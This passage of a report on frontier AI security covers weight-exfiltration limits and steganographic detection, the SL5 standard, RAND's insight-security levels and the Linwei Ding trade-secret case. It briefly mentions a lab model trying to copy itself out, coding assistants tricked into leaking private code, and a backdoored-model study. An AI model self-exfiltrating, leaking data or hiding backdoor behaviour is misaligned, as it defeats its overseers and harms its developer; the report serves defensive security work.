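A limit is weak without good monitoring. With good monitoring, it works very well against theft of an uncompressed file but rather badly against theft of a heavily compressed one. Compression also gives the model less time to lose value during the theft. If the theft takes 347 days, free open-weight models will probably have overtaken the stolen one by the end, whereas a model stolen in 22 days will still be near the frontier.

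Smaller models weaken the defence as compression does, by reducing the amount of data a thief has to send out. At 100 kilobytes a second, an uncompressed 100-gigabyte model would take less than 12 days to steal. The company can't compensate by tightening the limit, because its answers to customers are as long as before. Models of a given ability therefore become easier to steal as developers learn to make them smaller.

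A limit on total traffic can't protect the weights of a popular public model, because the service's ordinary answers can add up to as much data as the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A service with 100 million daily users would then send out 3 terabytes of text every day, which is the size of the whole model in the example. The company therefore has to tell real answers from answers with stolen data hidden inside them.

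*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A language model picks its words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the model and the seed can rerun a question and get almost the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the words, and comparing it with the rerun reveals the changes. The company running the model logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample.

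The two runs are never quite identical, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time. A thief can hide a little data in that variation. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic without standing out. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

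This is a strong result, but it assumes the weights can't be compressed. If a thief could compress them by a factor of 16, as Brown and colleagues suggest, the 200 days would fall to about 13. The method also depends on accurate logs and an uncompromised checking server, and it doesn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences of their own. One was to retrain a model so that its weights compress badly, but this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder. Another was to rearrange the weights at intervals without changing how the model behaves, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model proved much more difficult.

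Watermarks did best. A company can hide a mark in each copy of the weights recording where and when it made the copy. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived further training intact. A watermark would let the company recognise a stolen model and work out where it leaked from, but it doesn't prevent theft. Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the mark deliberately.

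*CloakLM* (2026) describes a system for companies that run their models on other people's machines, where an attacker might tap the hardware directly. The system scrambles the layout of the weights in a chip's memory. Its developers found that this makes captured weights substantially harder to reconstruct and does not slow the model down.

### The SL5 Standard

RAND described SL5 in outline. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning that outline into requirements a company could build to. They wrote the first draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Contributors include OpenAI's chief of information security, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security and a former cybersecurity director of America's National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

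The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Six months looks optimistic, since most of the security professionals in Dean's workshop poll doubted that even the US government could do it that quickly. To make that timeline feasible, the Task Force wants the slow work done years in advance, so the first draft of the standard covers only requirements with long lead times.

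Under the standard, the weights stay in a weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building that run only code the company has tested and digitally signed. The enclaves sit inside a larger network where researchers and AI agents run experiments. This network can span several sites over encrypted links, but it has no connection to outside networks. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails. To stay under the limit, a company can send out a model's final answers without its intermediate reasoning, or do data-heavy work inside the enclave.

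Thiergart and colleagues do not say what the limit on data leaving the enclave should be. A limit of about 6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,000 words a second for the whole enclave, would keep a 3-terabyte model safe for a year from a thief who can compress it 16-fold. That is plenty for a research team reading results, but a service with 100 million users, each receiving ten pages a day, needs nearly 6 million words a second.

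The SL5 standard is therefore meant for models that a company keeps to itself, mainly at a company close to automating AI research completely. The standard predicts that by then the best model will be valuable mostly for the research it does inside the company, so the company will lose less by cutting it off from customers than it would today.

AI chips are among the slowest SL5 requirements to meet. They must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and manufacturers must design in this protection before production starts, which takes years. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the main processor for this protection, and Nvidia does not claim that they resist physical attack.

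Buildings also take time, because they need continuous walls, almost no windows, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an employee in. Shielded racks have to weaken stray radio signals by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of their power. Companies must also sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels and vet staff accordingly. At least two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times.

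The rule that restricts companies most may be the one that keeps each enclave in a single building. Data above the outgoing limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Some companies train models across several sites that constantly exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rule might make this infeasible, and list it as an open question. If they keep the rule, a company may have to choose between SL5 and the largest training runs it could otherwise manage.

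### Why companies may need government help

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why AI companies spend too little on security. First, the companies bear only part of the damage from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a company that slows down to protect its weights loses ground to rivals that don't.

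Even a company willing to accept the costs of SL5 would lack some of what it needs. Thiergart and colleagues model their background checks on government clearances, but the law limits which sources private employers can use. The strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies, are available only to the government and its contractors. A company may also have trouble finding anyone outside an intelligence agency who can simulate an intelligence agency's attack on its defences.

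Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a national programme lasting two or three years. The NSA would help companies find flaws in their software, and the Pentagon's research agency would develop ways of rewriting insecure code. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would build small secure data centres that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own these and operate them with companies. Every three months, teams from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception.

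The aim is to make SL5 available without yet requiring anyone to use it. Whether this is worth tens of billions depends on how much a lead of a few months matters. If it matters a great deal, a government that started building only after learning this would be years too late.

### How secure the laboratories are

Public evidence suggests that the leading laboratories are between SL2 and SL3, well short of what RAND thinks is needed to stop a state from stealing model weights. None of this evidence comes from an independent audit, and much of it dates from 2025.

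According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a developer whose policy promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for every kind of dangerous misuse it covers.

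When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced a stricter standard that included early limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for sensitive access to the weights. The standard was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Companies can do more than they have promised, so their commitments are an imperfect guide to their security, but outside evidence from 2026 is not much more encouraging. The AI 2027 team put both Anthropic and OpenAI below SL3 overall. Friendly hackers also broke into both companies that year, though neither break-in showed a way to reach the weights.

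### Known leaks and unknown thefts

There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing a leading laboratory's model weights. In 2024 RAND counted two leaks, both from copies that the companies had given to outsiders. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and the files appeared online within about a week. In January 2024, the head of Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models.

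The lack of a known state theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Attacks by capable groups usually go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation or because the government asks it to, and the thief also has reason to keep quiet.

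The lack of any publicly known state theft of frontier model weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose that, before checking the news, someone puts the chance of such a theft at 30 percent and thinks a quarter of such thefts would have come to light by now. Learning that none is known should lower their estimate only to about 24 percent. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against thefts that would be hard to hide. If a state had published a stolen frontier model or openly sold access to it, other developers would probably have recognised it.

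### AI as the attacker

RAND measures attackers by people, time and money, and AI changes how much work the money can buy. RAND's OC2 attacker is one person working for several weeks with $10,000. If AI agents could do a security expert's work for $10 an hour, that budget would buy 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. The OC2 attacker would still be well behind ten members of a crime syndicate, who put in about 5,200 hours over three months. At $2 an hour, the same budget would buy 5,000 hours, nearly as many as the syndicate's.

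This is still a supposition, but the tools are getting better. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has broken into a simulated company network, though not reliably. An attacker with enough computing power can keep trying, but a real network has defenders who might notice the failed attempts.

AI will probably matter less at the top of the scale. States already have plenty of skilled hackers, and their other advantages, such as recruiting an employee, tapping a cable or getting someone into a building, are harder to automate. But states also have a supply of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and AI that finds such flaws cheaply would make this advantage less exclusive.

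Defenders can use the same tools. Nevo worries that they will be slower, because they have to test and approve a new system before relying on it, while attackers can use it at once. AI companies have an advantage over hospitals and power companies because they can search their own code for flaws with their strongest models before anyone else has them. Whether they do this quickly enough matters more than whether the tools help attackers or defenders more in general.

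RAND's lists of measures therefore go out of date faster than its definitions. SL3 still means security that can stop an OC3 attacker, but RAND chose the measures based on what such attackers could do in 2024. A company that adopted the whole SL3 list that year and then changed nothing might no longer be at SL3.

AI can also attack from inside a laboratory, where the laboratory's own agents read its code, run its experiments and sometimes hold the kind of access that RAND wanted to restrict to a few dozen people. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider. They expect the defences against spies to catch much of this behaviour, but have left measures aimed specifically at such models for a later version of the standard.

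## Protecting research know-how: RAND's 2026 framework

A company could protect its model weights perfectly and still lose the methods for making the next model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore extended the five levels of defence from weights to insights. They describe what a company would probably have to do to keep a given insight from a given grade of attacker, but they take no position on which insights it should keep secret.

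### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count know-how as an algorithmic insight only if it is new and materially improves an AI system. This excludes general knowledge that is already public. They also exclude weights and raw data.

One of their examples is a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller model on more. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a result known as Chinchilla scaling. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the newer rule cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models of the time.

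That rule fits in a sentence, so the best protection for weights, a limit on outgoing data, would not protect it. A limit that would make stealing a 3-terabyte model take a year would let a one-kilobyte note out in less than a second.

Insights are also scattered across files and people's memories, and researchers can give one away over dinner at a conference without realising it was secret. Some insights are visible in the product. Once OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, its rivals knew the approach worked. Large insights are safer, since nobody can memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.

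### Forty-four ways to learn a secret

Twenty experts took part in the study, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They judged which grades of attacker could use each attack method and how well defences would work. The researchers converted yes-or-no answers into scores on a five-point scale, then compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to find levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

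The group included only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, and nearly everyone else came from security. Their ratings are therefore better evidence of how spies might get in than of how much the defences would burden researchers. The ratings are also hard to check, because the appendix meant to contain the full scores has none.

The study lists 44 methods in the same nine categories that RAND used for weights.

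| Category | Methods for weights | Methods for insights | Example for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | Attacking a researcher's out-of-date laptop |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 | Using a password left in shared code |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | Breaking the encryption |
| Bypassing security altogether | 3 | 2 | Finding a forgotten copy of a document |
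| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | Drawing out a researcher in friendly conversation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | Photographing a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 | Reading a screen over someone's shoulder |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Setting up a fake research partnership |

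The growth is mostly in watching and listening, which are of little use for stealing a huge file. The experts worried most about human intelligence, including information that employees reveal by accident.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated several methods highly feasible for every grade of attacker, even an amateur with $1,000. These include tricking staff, using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and learning from former employees. All of them depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The paper cites a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, about half of which took less than 15 minutes. The experiment suggests that ordinary offices do little to prevent this kind of snooping, although it wasn't about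 AI laboratories.

### Five levels of compartments

The framework's main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into separate areas and letting people into only the ones they need. A spy in one area then learns only part of what the company knows. The insight security levels (ISLs) follow the same scheme as the levels for weights, and each builds on the matching weight level.

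| Level | Attacker | Compartments | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | None | Very little |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it | Security training, managed phones, less open discussion |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Named compartments with access lists and monitored transfers | No personal devices or USB drives, monitoring of behaviour, spot checks |
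| ISL4 | Leading states' standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, searches on leaving, review of papers and social media |
| ISL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | Separate facilities, staff and suppliers | No remote work, security clearances, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through every level. At a fictional company, the training team has a recipe that greatly reduces the compute a model needs. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the savings depend on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read.

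At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who provides a summary. At ISL3, someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer triggers an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and it reaches her on a removable disk.

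Chen always gets an answer, but at the higher levels it covers only the question she asked. If something else in the recipe would have changed her plans for the data, she might never find out.

The experts agreed on compartmentalisation and on most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical security. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and radio shielding were worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential for defending against states. They also disagreed about measures that slow research. Hardly anyone denied that the strict measures improve security or that they cost a lot, so the argument was about whether a particular company's secrets are worth the disruption.

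### What an insight is worth

RAND doesn't put a value on any insight, but the pace of progress allows a rough estimate. If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every eight months, then:

value in compute = 2^(months of progress ÷ 8)

A year of progress is equivalent to having about 2.8 times the compute, and six months to about 1.7 times. A rival that stole six months of progress could use 60,000 chips for work that would otherwise have taken 100,000.

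The eight-month figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. They measured only pre-training, not post-training methods such as learning from human feedback. They also warn that their approach is unreliable for short periods and for individual innovations, so the figure for six months is only an illustration.

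Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of a sixfold gain per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. Its 60-fold figure depends partly on weightings chosen by judgement.

| Estimate | One year of progress | Six months of progress |
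|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times the compute | 1.3 times |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.4 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7.7 times |

This uncertainty also affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. If the high estimates are right, insights are worth more today and could soon become much more important.

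An insight's value also depends on how many chips the thief has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a more demanding one. They tested only small models, but if the pattern holds, a state with few chips gets less out of the same stolen idea. That weakens RAND's argument that insights let a rival make up for worse hardware.

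### Ideas that spread lawfully

The calculation above treats all progress as secret, but rivals can read about much of it in published papers. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling made up 88 percent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. Stealing either would only have let a rival start using it sooner. But companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, didn't describe the model's architecture or training method.

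Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Differences between companies explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in performance on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These differences could come from secret techniques, better data or better engineering. Among the very best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Private know-how mattered more for making small models efficient, so stolen insights may help a rival build good, cheap models more than they help it take the lead.

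RAND uses DeepSeek as its example of a rival making up for limited hardware, because it trained competitive models with far less compute than American companies used. DeepSeek's innovations and its use of distillation show the value of good methods, but they aren't evidence that it stole any insights. The often-quoted figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run of one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

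Employees who leave also take insights with them. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, one of them for OpenAI. California, where many of the leading developers are based, won't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. RAND treats former employees as a risk and recommends confidentiality agreements and formal exit procedures. These may help against someone who copies files, as the convicted Google engineer Linwei Ding did, but they help much less against a researcher who remembers which experiments failed and doesn't repeat them in the next job. Trade secret law can cover what people remember, but it lets them use their general skills, and the two are hard to separate.

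Compartments limit how much any one person can take. But once an idea has spread to several companies, one company may do little to protect it by moving to ISL4 if its competitors stay at ISL2.

### What secrecy costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that ISL4 and ISL5 would change how researchers work, but don't estimate how much the levels would slow research. Suppose better security means that a company's ideas take eight months to reach a rival instead of two, a gain of six months. If compartments slow the company's research by 10 percent, it loses 1.2 months a year to a rival that would otherwise keep pace. The gain is then gone after five years, or after one year if compartments slow research by half. The strictest levels therefore make most sense for a few exceptional insights, or for a short period when a lead is unusually important. A company can keep that option open by preparing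 secure buildings and vetting staff early, as RAND suggests.

AI agents make the trade-off harder. An assistant that can read all of a company's code is more useful than one limited to one compartment, but it can also pass secrets to employees who aren't cleared to see them. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract code and passwords from private projects.

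Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether AI is safe. At ISL4, the company reviews papers that touch on sensitive research, and at ISL5 staff can't discuss protected insights outside approved areas. RAND's own study benefited from openness, since its evidence that someone could plant hidden behaviour in a model comes from a paper Anthropic published. That paper found that standard safety training failed to remove such behaviour. Learning from human feedback, RAND's example of an insight worth stealing, is also a way to make models behave better. If its inventors had kept it secret, other developers would have had to do without it or find it themselves.

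A company can let outsiders test a model without telling them how it was trained, and RAND recommends protecting whistleblowers at ISL2 and above. But some dangers may come from the training method itself, and an auditor who, like Dr Chen, sees only a summary of it has to trust the company to include what matters.

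## The Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files over the course of a year, and Google did not find out until months after he stopped. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would.

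Many of the details come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), and the guilty verdict doesn't confirm every allegation in it. But at trial Ding's lawyers mainly disputed whether the files were trade secrets and what he meant to do with them, not whether he had copied them.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had legitimate access to confidential information about them. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account. He pasted the contents of internal documents into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those from Google's network.

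Reports of how much he transferred vary because they count different things. The government said he transferred 1,255 documents, totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors asked the jury to treat 105 of those documents as trade secrets. These are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" that the US Department of Justice cited when it announced the verdict in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

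The trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and the machines that hold them. They also covered a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories in the indictment included model weights or training methods. The software documents were the closest to what Ding planned to sell.

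### His Chinese companies and the talent programme

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, an early-stage company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. From late October 2022 to late March 2023 Ding was in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money from investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

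MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan into its programme and took a 7 percent stake. Ding pitched the company at the firm's investor day in November 2023, The Wire China (2026) reported from his trial. A few days later he sent colleagues a document about Google's computing platform. According to the document, they "just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

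The evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state dates from that autumn. His presentation to investors cited national policies that encourage AI. In December he prepared an application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people working abroad in return for bringing their knowledge to China. Ding wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". A Zhisuan memo from the same month listed government agencies and universities as potential customers.

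### How the copying went unnoticed

Google already logged file transfers to outside storage and restricted network access for employees travelling in China. Its systems also raised an alert if someone's account was in use in one place while their badge opened a door in another. Ding still uploaded files for a year. Prosecutors wrote that copying through the notes app helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because each PDF was a new file with no obvious link to the original.

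Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but the earlier files were still in his first account. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. He downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

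On 29 December Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at a public pitch in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they had begun. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

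Google had the records to reconstruct the theft, but nobody put them together in time. A full search of his logs after the first alert would probably have exposed him three weeks earlier, before he downloaded the files. A limit on outgoing data would have made no difference, because 14,000 pages of plain text come to about 42 megabytes, which would take seven minutes to send at 100 kilobytes a second.

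Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). If so, Google shared them too widely to meet even the second of RAND's five security levels for protecting insights.

### The two offences

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. Eleven months later they replaced these with 14 counts, as the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* announced. They charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets.

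| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Any trade secret |
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying or possessing it without permission | The same |
| Benefit | Intending an economic benefit for anyone except the owner | Intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
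| Harm | Intending or knowing that the owner will suffer | No such requirement |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Under both sections, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it isn't generally known. A "foreign instrumentality" includes any company or institution that a foreign government substantially owns or controls.

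Ding asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing. US District Judge Vince Chhabria refused. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that economic espionage requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a government can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. But the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a government, not just himself or China's economy in general.

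Chhabria let the case go ahead because Zhisuan's plan to serve public bodies could, if proved, show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state. But he already thought it "dubious" that Ding wanted to do so, rather than profit from an opportunity the state offered.

### The verdict and the acquittal

The trial in San Francisco lasted 11 days. The defence argued that Google had failed to protect the documents properly, that its confidentiality labels made no sense and that some of the information was already public in patents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. Prosecutors replied that the copying matched Ding's work on his start-up. They argued in closing that he uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial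 Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Copying a secret with the necessary intent is enough for either offence, so the verdict does not establish that Zhisuan built anything with the files or that anyone else received them. Prosecutors had good evidence that Ding planned to reproduce Google's technology. Their experts said the documents would let him skip much of the design work, though that does not show he did so.

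Ding then asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's case summary, *USA v. Ding*. On 29 June, Chhabria also upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

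The espionage counts failed largely because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies began in September 2023, while the indictment charged him with stealing the secrets between June 2022 and April 2023. To be guilty, he had to have the required intent when he stole them. Prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

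Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. He was applying to the talent programme by then, so the dates fitted much better. Prosecutors called the download part of the same continuing crime, but Chhabria replied that they had never presented it to the jury as a theft of trade secrets. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences".

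On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give it any secrets. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). A judge can overturn a conviction in this way only if no reasonable jury could have reached it on the evidence.

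On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. By October he was appealing his conviction. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, because winning would restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that they would have to meet a demanding standard.

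### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its backers

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Rongshu, the company that had offered Ding a job, was not among them.

The department used the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which does not require proof that anyone meant to help a foreign government. Under the act, the president identifies foreigners who have committed or significantly supported a major theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the government's first use of the act, that February, against a Russian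 broker and two companies.

The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five companies or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. They do not freeze the companies' assets. The investment ban could hurt MiraclePlus if it raises money from Americans, but it probably matters less to a small start-up in Shanghai. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and declared its "firm opposition", as Tang (2026) reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*.

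Two months after the acquittal, VOA still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

### State spying or private ambition

One reading of the case is that the law is too narrow for China, where private gain and state goals overlap. The government announces which technologies it wants, pays people to bring knowledge home and buys from the companies they found. An engineer can respond to these incentives without meeting an official, and the state may benefit as much as if it had sent a spy. Before the acquittal, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the theft as "on behalf of the Chinese government" in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

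But the law already covers thieves who know that their theft will benefit a government, even if no government asked for their help. If citing national policy in a pitch were enough to prove that knowledge, almost anyone who stole technology to start an AI company in China would count as a spy, because China's government encourages AI companies of every kind. Part of the problem was also how this case was charged. Prosecutors would have had a stronger argument about intent if they had charged the December download as a separate theft, though Chhabria might still have thought that Ding only wanted the government's money.

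The opposite reading is that prosecutors presented a man's private ambition as state spying. After the verdict, a senior FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Prosecutors did not have to prove that, and Chhabria found that the trial evidence did not support even the lesser claim they did have to prove. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not suggest an intelligence operation.

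Critics had made similar complaints about the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 to counter Chinese economic espionage. The programme also prosecuted scientists solely for allegedly hiding ties to Chinese institutions. The department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even where nobody had stolen anything. Critics said the department was prosecuting people who had at worst made minor administrative mistakes, according to the American Institute of Physics.

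The best-known failure was the case against Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors accused of hiding his link to a Beijing university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every count. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports that the judge found no evidence that Hu had intended to deceive NASA. The legal scholar Margaret Lewis called the ruling a "stinging rebuke" in The China Project's *Chinese-born professor in Tennessee cleared of all spying charges* (2021). When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged that many people saw the programme as biased, but denied that bias had driven its cases.

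The programme also caught real spies. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. Ding's case falls between Xu's and Hu's. Like Hu, he won an acquittal because prosecutors could not prove what he intended, but unlike Hu he had taken something valuable, lied about it and arranged for a colleague to fake his presence at work. On the public evidence, he was a thief who hoped to sell to the Chinese government.

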